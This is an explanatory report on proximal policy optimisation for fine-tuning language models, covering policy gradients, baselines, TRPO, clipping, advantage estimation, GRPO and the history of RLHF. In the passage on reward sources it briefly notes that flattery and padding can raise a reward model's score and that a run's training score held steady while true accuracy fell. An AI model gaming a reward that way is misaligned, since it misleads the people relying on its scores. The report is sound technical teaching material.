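# Proximal policy optimisation in the fine-tuning of generative models: why it became the default and why it is unstable

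## What does it mean to fine-tune a generative model by reinforcement learning?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, built for simulated robots and video games. Within a few years it became the standard way to adjust large language models to human preferences, and developers later applied it to image generators. It also has a reputation for breaking down partway through training.

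A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other content. This report mainly concerns language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one of them. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, where it learns only to predict the next token. After pretraining, the network continues a prompt instead of answering it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, may respond with more quiz questions about capitals.

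Fine-tuning trains this predictor further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own outputs, a judge of some kind scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Why imitation falls short

Supervised fine-tuning takes a demonstration, usually written by a person, and raises the probability of each token that the demonstrator wrote next. It is stable, takes little compute, and is often enough to teach a format or a tone. It works less well when the goal is a property of the whole output. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted good summaries of Reddit posts, and pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that supervised fine-tuning treats an invented fact and a harmless change of synonym as the same kind of mistake. It also trains the model to imitate the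 bad demonstrations along with the good ones.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes a second mismatch, which it calls exposure bias. During imitation, the model always predicts the next word from human-written text, but in use it must continue its own text, including its mistakes, which then accumulate.

Verma, for example, fine-tuned a model on thousands of traces in which an expert queried a search engine, found the results inadequate and searched again. On a real question, the model searched once and answered despite getting mediocre results, because it had learned to imitate searching but not to judge when to stop.

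Training on a score can work much better than supervised training. In the Reddit experiment, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of that advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five points.

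It is not obvious why this should work, since a reward model learned from human comparisons holds no information beyond those comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under ideal conditions (exact optimisation, and a reward model and policy of matching expressive power) training through a reward model produces the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly. They suggest that reinforcement learning still does better in practice because judging an output is often easier than producing a good one. A fairly simple reward model is easy to learn from the data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under such a model. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which seems appropriately cautious.

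Reinforcement learning builds on abilities the model already has. In Verma's runs, which used one to eight graphics processors, it raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three points. The model had mostly become more reliable at finding answers it could already produce.

### Why nobody can just differentiate the score

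Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the objective changes with each weight. Training moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the objective. Differentiating the score of a whole output with respect to the weights gives no useful gradient, because the output is sampled. The network's probabilities vary smoothly with its weights, but the sampler returns one whole token. For the same random draw, a very small change to a weight either leaves the token and the score unchanged or produces a different token and makes the score jump. The derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. This holds even if the judge is itself a neural network, and a judge that runs unit tests has no derivative to begin with.

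Gumbel-Softmax, which *Judge the Judges* (2019) describes in a study of machine-written reviews, replaces the discrete draw with a smooth blend of tokens so that gradients can pass through it. But the judge must then be differentiable and able to score blends that are not text. Reinforcement learning differentiates the probability of the scored output instead of the score.

### Writing as a series of decisions

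To apply reinforcement learning, one describes writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token. The transition to the next state simply appends that token, with no chance involved. The policy is the language model itself, since a rule that gives a probability to each possible action is exactly what it already computes. A rollout is one complete output sampled for a prompt. (Image generators fit the same scheme, with a denoising step as the action.)

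The number of possible outputs is enormous. At each step there are usually 32,000 to 128,000 tokens to choose from, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Even with the vocabulary of about 10,000 words that Ranzato and colleagues assumed in 2015, there are about 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sequences. A policy that began by writing at random would never find a good one, so in practice reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to write competently by imitation.

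The reward is sparse too. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines it as zero for every token except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. A model that writes a 500-token response therefore makes 500 decisions and receives one score for all of them.

The reward commonly comes from one of two sources. One is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and training fits the scores so that the difference between them predicts the choice. Under the usual formula, equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first response, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Stiennon and colleagues used about 64,000 comparisons. The other source is a verifier, a program that checks a rule, such as whether the final answer to a sum is right. Flattery and padding can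 raise a reward model's score but not a verifier's, though a verifier may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while true accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### The policy gradient

The quantity to increase is the expected reward: for each possible output, multiply its probability by its reward, then add everything up. The weights affect only the probabilities, so the gradient of this sum is each reward times the gradient of a probability. Nobody can add up 10⁸⁰ terms. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm, and that small piece of algebra turns the sum into an average over outputs that the policy samples. Averages can be estimated from a handful of samples. Since the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

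∇J(θ) = E [ R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected reward, x for the prompt, y for the sampled output, R for its reward and π for the policy. E is the average over prompts and sampled outputs, and ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase what follows it. Training samples an output, finds the direction that would make each of its tokens more likely, and moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that uses this gradient, dates from 1992.

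This estimate is very noisy. If all rewards are positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled output, including poor ones, and the better outputs are favoured reliably only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline, a reference level for the reward, reduces this noise. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that without a baseline we cannot tell whether a reward of 10 is good or bad. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. Because probabilities always sum to one, an equal push on every output cancels exactly when weighted by how often each output occurs. As Han and Hu explain, this holds provided the baseline does not depend on the output being judged.

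The baseline is usually the value function, V(s), which is the average reward the policy goes on to earn from state s. Q(s, a) is the same average when the next token is fixed as a. The advantage of that token, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much the average reward after choosing it exceeds the policy's average from the same state.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy gives answer A probability 0.6 and answer B probability 0.4, and A earns a reward of 1 while B earns 0. The baseline is the average reward, 0.6, so A's advantage is +0.4 and B's is −0.6.

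If the policy samples A, the positive advantage raises A's probability, and if it samples B, the negative advantage lowers B's probability, which also raises A's because there are only two answers. If a single weight, the log-odds of A, controls the choice, a step of size 1 raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.64 after a sample of A and to 0.68 after a sample of B, so the less expected result moves the policy further.

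*ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing noise in this kind of training, calculates the variance of the update in the same two-answer setting, both without a baseline and with the value function as the baseline. The first two rows below use its formulas, and the same arithmetic extends to wrong baselines.

| Baseline | Push towards A after sampling A | Push towards A after sampling B | Average push | Variance |
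|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | +0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.0384 |
| 0.6 (true value) | +0.16 | +0.36 | 0.24 | 0.0096 |
| 0.9 (too high) | +0.04 | +0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0600 |
| 2.0 (far too high) | −0.40 | +1.20 | 0.24 | 0.6144 |

Changing the baseline changes the noise in the updates but not the average update. A baseline that is 0.3 too high makes the updates noisier than using none. With a baseline of 2, the policy moves away from the right answer every time it samples it, and only the samples of B move it back.

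Some baselines give lower variance than the true value. In this example, a baseline of 0.4 would remove the noise altogether, and *ABC* shows that once A's probability passes two thirds, the value function adds variance compared with no baseline. Lambert's statement in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the advantage gives the lowest variance theoretically possible is therefore too strong. The value function does protect against the effect of the rewards' overall level. Adding 10 to both rewards raises the variance without a baseline from 0.04 to about 26, whereas a value baseline also rises by 10 and leaves the variance unchanged.

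A poor baseline may do more than add noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for one-step choices like this one, the baseline can determine whether learning converges.

### Spread, drift and stale data

One way to describe what training does to a policy's probabilities is to measure their entropy, or how spread out they are. Entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability of each answer the policy samples. If there are two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06, and the policy almost always gives the same answer.

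KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, over samples from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first's probability for the sample divided by the second's. If a policy's probabilities for two outputs move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.1, the new policy's KL divergence from the old one is 0.23. The old policy's divergence from the new one is 0.31, so the order matters. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the reward to make the policy less likely to settle on a single sort of output and to keep its text close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

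The policy gradient also assumes that the data are on-policy, meaning that the outputs it averages over were sampled from the current policy. After one update the weights have changed, and the same rollouts are off-policy because they came from a different policy than the one being trained. Generating text is slow, so developers would rather reuse a batch for several updates than discard it. Han and Hu name two more causes of off-policy data. When generation and training run in parallel, the generator may be using old weights. The sampling software also often computes slightly different token probabilities from the training software, even with identical weights.

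The standard correction weights each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. These ratios can become extreme as the two policies diverge, and PPO's clipped objective addresses this problem.

### The four networks

PPO in its classic form for language models keeps four networks in play. Shen and colleagues list them with their roles:

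| Network | What it does | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the token probabilities from which drift is measured | No |
| Reward model | Scores each complete response | No |
| Critic | Estimates the value function at each token | Yes |

*HetRL* (2025), which concerns the hardware side of such training, describes one training step as follows. The policy generates a response to every prompt in the batch. The reference model computes the log-probability of each token in those responses, the reward model scores the responses, and the critic estimates values. The policy and the critic then update their weights using these results. When a verifier supplies the reward, a program replaces the reward model, leaving three networks.

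The critic and the reward model both read text and return a number, but the reward model scores a finished response, while the critic takes an unfinished one and estimates the reward still to come. Generalised advantage estimation combines the critic's estimates with the observed reward to give each token an advantage. Stiennon and colleagues started their critic from the reward model's weights and made the policy, reward model and critic the same size. They kept the critic's weights entirely separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in training. The critic has to keep learning for as long as the policy does, because each update to the policy changes the average reward the critic estimates.

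## How does PPO work, and what was it built for?

The plain policy gradient is meant to take only one step on each batch of data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that taking several steps on the same batch often causes "destructively large policy updates".

Suppose a policy gives an action a probability of 40%, and the only sample of that action in a batch gets an advantage of −0.6 through bad luck. One step lowers the action's probability a little, and over many batches the good and bad luck average out. But more steps on the same sample keep lowering the probability, and the push gets stronger as the action becomes rarer. If a single weight (the action's log-odds) controls the choice, ten steps on this sample with a learning rate of 1 take the probability from 40% to 0.4%.

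In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data, so a bad update also damages the next batch, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays the same. For example, a simulated robot that can no longer stand will mostly collect data about lying on the floor. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that updates that are too large can make performance collapse for this reason, while updates that are too small waste data.

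### Trust region policy optimisation

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) examined how far a policy can move before data collected under the old policy stop being a reliable guide. Its algorithm, TRPO, is the direct ancestor of PPO, which followed two years later.

It starts from an exact identity. The new policy's expected reward equals the old policy's expected reward plus the sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's rollouts. Computing that sum would require rollouts from the new policy, which do not exist yet. TRPO therefore averages over the old rollouts and reweights each action by its probability ratio:

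L(θ) = E [ ρₜ(θ) · Aₜ ],  where ρₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ the state, Aₜ the advantage, and π_old the policy that collected the data. The ratio in this surrogate objective corrects for the new policy choosing different actions, but not for those actions leading to different states. For example, a robot that learns to lean further forward reaches postures that are missing from the old data. The surrogate has the same gradient as the true objective when the new policy still equals π_old, but the two objectives diverge as the policy changes.

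Schulman and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let α be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, meaning the share of probability that has moved from some actions to others. Let M be the largest advantage in absolute value, and let γ be the discount factor, which shrinks a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ. Then:

true improvement ≥ improvement predicted from old states − 4γM α² / (1 − γ)²

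If the advantages are exact, a policy never gets worse when each update maximises the right-hand side of the bound. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts its account of current algorithms for language models from a bound of this kind.

In practice the bound permits only tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient on α² is about 40,000 times M, while the predicted improvement is at most 200αM. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below about 0.005, which means moving less than half a percent of the probability in any state. TRPO replaces the penalty with a hard constraint, which is easier to set. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy, averaged over states, below a fixed limit, which was 0.01 in the robot experiments. That limit allows a total variation of up to about 0.07 in a typical state, so the guarantee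 that motivated TRPO doesn't cover the steps it takes.

The constraint helped in simulated swimming, hopping and walking tasks. TRPO learned all three, while a closely related method with a fixed penalty coefficient learned the easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward.

To find each update, TRPO approximates the surrogate by a straight line and the KL divergence by a quadratic, uses an iterative method called conjugate gradient to find the best direction, and then searches along that direction for a suitable step length. This requires information about the curvature of the KL divergence as well as ordinary gradients. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues called TRPO "relatively complicated" and said it was incompatible with networks that contain noise, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, and with networks whose policy and critic share weights.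 Dropout is probably a problem because it changes the policy's probabilities even when the weights stay the same, and weight sharing is probably a problem because training the critic moves the shared weights outside the control of the constraint. PPO was designed to keep TRPO's reliability while using ordinary gradient steps.

### The clipped objective

PPO drops the constraint and changes the surrogate itself, so that large changes in the ratio stop paying off:

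L_clip(θ) = E [ min( ρₜ Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2, so an action that had probability 0.40 when the policy sampled it can rise to 0.48 or fall to 0.32 before clipping applies.

The table works through the possible cases outside this range.

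| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the ratio |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the ratio |

A good action whose probability has already risen by half contributes a constant 1.2 to the objective, which has no gradient, so the sample stops affecting the update. The gradient is also zero for a bad action whose probability has already halved.

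The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. Suppose the probability of a bad action has risen by half, perhaps because updates for other actions changed the same weights. Clipping alone would give a constant −1.2, which has no gradient, so training would not correct the mistake. The minimum selects the unclipped −1.5, which still has a gradient, so training brings the probability back down. PPO therefore ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

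Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not stop the movement. All ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so the first step is the same as it would be without clipping, however large it is. After a sample's gradient has vanished, nothing from that sample pulls the ratio back, and other samples can carry it further through the shared weights. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, accordingly say that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region. It is still a sensible thing to aim for. Xie and colleagues note that the average distance of the ratio from 1 is exactly twice the total variation, so if every ratio did stay between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation could not exceed 0.1. (The large vocabularies of language models make the gap between the aim and the result more serious.)

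### Estimating the advantages

PPO gets its advantages from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. It is built from the critic's prediction errors:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and V is the critic's estimate. The error is positive if the reward plus the critic's new estimate exceeds what the critic predicted one step earlier. GAE adds up the errors from step t onwards, with shrinking weights:

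Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The hat marks an estimate. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate relies on the critic.

Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1 at the end, and γ = 1. The critic estimates a value of 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.3 before the third. The value after the third token is 0 because there is no more reward to earn.

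| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimate before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Prediction error δ | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | +0.45 | +0.37 | +0.70 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.70 |

With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Its errors add noise to the gradient but don't change its average. The noise can be considerable, because each token's advantage also depends on all the tokens randomly sampled after it.

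With λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage solely because the critic's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.3. If the critic is right, that token was a mistake that the third token repaired, and GAE has identified it even though the response succeeded. If the critic is wrong, training discourages a good token, and collecting more data with the same critic does not help. Schulman and colleagues regarded this kind of bias as worse than noise because it can prevent convergence or lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

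Setting λ below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is inaccurate, whereas setting γ below 1 does so even with a perfect critic. In the original experiments on generalised advantage estimation, the best λ was accordingly much lower than the best γ. PPO's robot experiments used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which gives a prediction error 100 steps later a weight of about 0.2%. That suits robots that earn rewards at nearly every step. A language model often gets its only reward hundreds of tokens after the one being evaluated, and the advantage estimate then depends much more on the critic.

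### The full training loop

The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and a target. A common target is the advantage estimate plus the critic's earlier value. PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to keep trying different actions. The full objective is:

L = L_clip − c₁ · (value error)² + c₂ · entropy

Schulman and colleagues set c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01 on Atari games. For the robots, they used separate networks for the policy and critic, which made c₁ irrelevant, and they left out the entropy bonus.

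One round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, often in several copies of the environment at once, and record the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
2. Compute the advantages with GAE.
3. Shuffle the data, split them into minibatches, and take a gradient step on each. Repeat this for several passes over the whole batch, always computing the ratio against the recorded probabilities.
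4. Discard the data and start again with the updated policy.

For the smaller robot tasks, each batch contained 2,048 time steps. PPO made ten passes over the batch in minibatches of 64, taking 320 gradient steps where the plain policy gradient would take one. The Atari settings were more conservative, with three passes over 1,024 time steps in minibatches of 256, or 12 gradient steps. The Atari clipping range also started at 0.1 and shrank to zero during training.

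Tan and colleagues describe PPO as two nested loops, in which the inner loop estimates an update and the outer loop applies it in full. The outer loop can instead rescale the update before applying it, which improved results by 5 to 10% over a heavily tuned PPO baseline on two of three collections of control tasks.

Implementations often add a further limit on policy changes. OpenAI's teaching version of the algorithm, documented in *Proximal Policy Optimization*, sets ε to 0.2 and allows up to 80 policy steps per batch, but it can stop early based on an estimate of the KL divergence, with a default target of 0.01.

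The 2017 paper also offered a version with a KL penalty, which can replace clipping or accompany it. The objective is the plain surrogate minus β times the KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch. After each update, the algorithm measures this divergence and adjusts β for the next round, doubling it if the divergence is more than 1.5 times a chosen target and halving it if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. This penalty limits the change in a single update, and the policy it compares against is replaced every round, whereas the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used measures drift from a frozen reference model.

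### The 2017 experiments

Schulman and colleagues compared these objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged one walk. Each variant trained for a million time steps per task, with three random seeds. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs.

| Objective | Settings | Average score |
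|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The surrogate does badly without restraint, but its average score is negative because of a single task, the half cheetah (a two-legged runner), where training left the policy far worse than random. The unrestrained version also used the learning rate and number of passes listed for the other variants, which may have been too high for it.

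The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher on average than the best penalised one, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the clipped version's score by 0.12. The paper gives no error bars for these averages. The results suggest that having some limit on the update matters a great deal and that clipping is a good way to impose one with little computation.

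Clipped PPO also beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all of the seven tasks. In a separate demonstration, a simulated humanoid trained with it learned to run towards a moving target and to get up off the ground while being pelted with cubes.

PPO was compared on 49 Atari games with two other methods that combine a policy with a critic, A2C and ACER, the second of which stores old experience and reuses it. Each algorithm played each game in three trials. Measured by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. Measured by reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. PPO and ACER each beat the other by a wide margin in some games. ACER finished with about 38,800 points to PPO's 11,400 in Demon Attack, and PPO finished with about 9,900 to ACER's 50 in Kangaroo.

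On Atari, PPO learned quickly but was not the strongest algorithm by the end of training. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms", the paper that introduced it, claimed only that PPO performed similarly to ACER and was much simpler. OpenAI, which developed PPO, announced in July 2017 that it had become the company's default algorithm because of its "ease of use and good performance".

### Where did the gains come from?

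Later work on control tasks cast doubt on whether clipping explained PPO's lead over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the PPO paper with OpenAI's released code and found nine additions that the paper barely described or left out. Among other things, the code rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised the robot's observations, initialised the networks in a particular way, lowered the learning rate over time and clipped changes in the critic's estimates. None of these additions is specific to PPO, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO.

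They trained at least 80 agents for each combination. The table gives average rewards, including those for a version of PPO that kept such additions but did not clip the ratio.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO as released | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
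| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without its additions, PPO performs about as well as plain TRPO on the walker task and only modestly better on the hopper and humanoid tasks. With the same additions, TRPO comes close to PPO on the walker and hopper and clearly beats it on the humanoid. These results support the conclusion of Engstrom and colleagues that the additions account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

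Their finding that clipping is unnecessary needs more qualification. Unclipped PPO roughly matched the standard version on the hopper and humanoid but was clearly worse on the walker. It also benefited from a search over the additions, while standard PPO used a fixed set. The search settled on learning rates between four and eight times lower than standard PPO's, which suggests that smaller steps limited how far the policy moved, as clipping is meant to do. This would also explain why removing clipping did more harm in 2017, when the unclipped version used a learning rate of 0.0003, compared with 0.00002 to 0.00007 here.

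The same researchers measured how far each update moved the policy. The largest ratios regularly exceeded 1 + ε even on the training data, yet the average KL divergence stayed small. The KL divergence developed differently over training in PPO with and without the additions, although both used the same clipped objective. Their explanation is that the size of an update depends heavily on the optimiser, which would also help explain why PPO is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

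Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tested more than 50 design choices by training over 250,000 agents on five robot tasks. PPO's clipped objective beat the alternatives on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth. When each objective had its own best settings, PPO's still led on the two hardest tasks. The plain policy gradient did poorly, probably because it cannot handle data that become off-policy during repeated passes, which were crucial for learning from limited data. TRPO was not among the alternatives, so these more favourable results do not contradict the earlier comparison.

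Many of the smaller choices mattered too. Initialising the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on the humanoid by 66%, although papers rarely mention this setting. Normalising observations was crucial on four of the five tasks. Clipping the critic's changes, as the released PPO code does, made results worse. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties gave no significant help on four tasks, perhaps because clipping and careful initialisation already served the same purpose. Separate networks for the policy and critic did better than a shared one on four tasks, which weakens the complaint that TRPO rules out sharing.

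Small networks controlling simulated joints are very different from language models, and there is no reason to expect all of these findings to carry over. The general lesson that implementation matters has lasted, however. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm and warns that two versions of PPO can behave differently even with the same clipped objective.

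### GRPO: the clipped loss without a critic

Many later systems for language models keep PPO's clipped loss but remove its critic. The best-known method of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematical problems.

GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and scores each of them. Every token in response i then gets the same advantage:

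Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Rᵢ is the reward for response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group's mean takes the place of the critic's estimate for the prompt. Nothing replaces the critic's estimates within a response, so GRPO cannot tell a good step from a bad one in the same answer unless the rewards themselves do so. (*DeepSeekMath* also tested a version that scores each reasoning step.)

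Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one of four responses is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one in 64 is correct, its advantage is +7.9 and the others get −0.13, so a rare success counts for much more. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. In practice, a small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.

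Including a response's own reward in the group mean only shrinks the update slightly, even though a baseline is not supposed to depend on the output being judged. This is because subtracting the group mean is the same as subtracting the mean of the other responses and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

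GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped expression, with a ratio for every token. The original GRPO loss averages the result over the tokens of each response, then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model. PPO for language models usually puts that penalty in the reward instead. Lambert points out that removing the critic saves the memory needed for an extra set of model weights, but that GRPO typically needs many more samples per prompt. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a critic would have helped.

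In the original GRPO experiments, DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question and made only one update per batch. All the ratios were therefore 1 when the gradient was computed, and clipping had no effect. Clipping becomes active when developers take several steps on a batch or train on data from an older policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with the KL penalty and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, but both keep the clipped loss.

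## Why did developers of language models choose PPO?

Until GRPO and similar methods spread, most language models trained on human preferences used the full PPO algorithm, including its critic. Four papers published between 2019 and 2022 established the practice. Only one gives a reason for choosing PPO, in half a sentence, and none reports comparing it with another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Any fuller explanation has to be inferred from what the researchers had available and which of PPO's advantages they later used.

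### Learning from human comparisons before PPO

Developers of language models took the idea of training a reward model on human comparisons from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent trained on the reward model's scores. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

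The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots. They wrote that any algorithm suited to the domain would do, but they preferred policy gradient methods because these could cope with a reward that changed as the reward model learned alongside the agent. TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward keeps changing, so they adjusted its entropy bonus, the only setting they changed.

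PPO was hardly an option yet. This work appeared in June 2017, and Schulman and colleagues published PPO that July.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

PPO reached large language models through OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model was trained to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and, separately, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for the style tasks, and people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The summarisation models were trained with 60,000 comparisons and mostly learned to copy whole sentences.

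Ziegler and colleagues took PPO from Baselines, OpenAI's public library of reinforcement-learning code, and gave no reason for the choice. They did check it against a theoretical optimum. If the aim is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model ρ, the best possible policy is:

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Here r is the reward for output y to prompt x. The optimal policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a smaller β allows it to differ more from ρ. The researchers estimated this policy's average reward by drawing many outputs from ρ and reweighting them. In a test with a smaller model and an automatic sentiment score as the reward, PPO fell well short of the optimum after two million samples, the number used in the main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap.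 PPO was therefore moving roughly towards the optimum, but slowly, and the test cannot establish whether another algorithm would have been faster.

The researchers suspected that poor human labels were limiting their summarisers, and the follow-up concentrated on labelling. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labellers closely, moved to models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and kept PPO without discussing the choice. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to running 320 graphics processors for a day), which may help explain why they did not repeat the training with a second algorithm.

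Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3 at sizes up to 175 billion parameters, producing InstructGPT. The model had to respond to whatever OpenAI's customers typed in, such as requests for a story or a list of ideas. Labellers preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On the choice of algorithm, Ouyang and colleagues wrote only that they were following Stiennon and colleagues. They thought that methods they had not tried might do even better, including expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate improved versions of its own outputs, and plain imitation of part of the comparison data.

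In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic explained their choice of PPO in only half a sentence, saying they used it "to stabilize RL training". They trained dialogue assistants with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They also made a very rough comparison with rejection sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model picks the best. Their final PPO-trained models did about as well as the best of 64 responses from a 52-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning, or better, although the two used different data and settings. If the comparison is even approximately right, PPO has a clear practical advantage, because rejection sampling has to generate 64 responses for every question.

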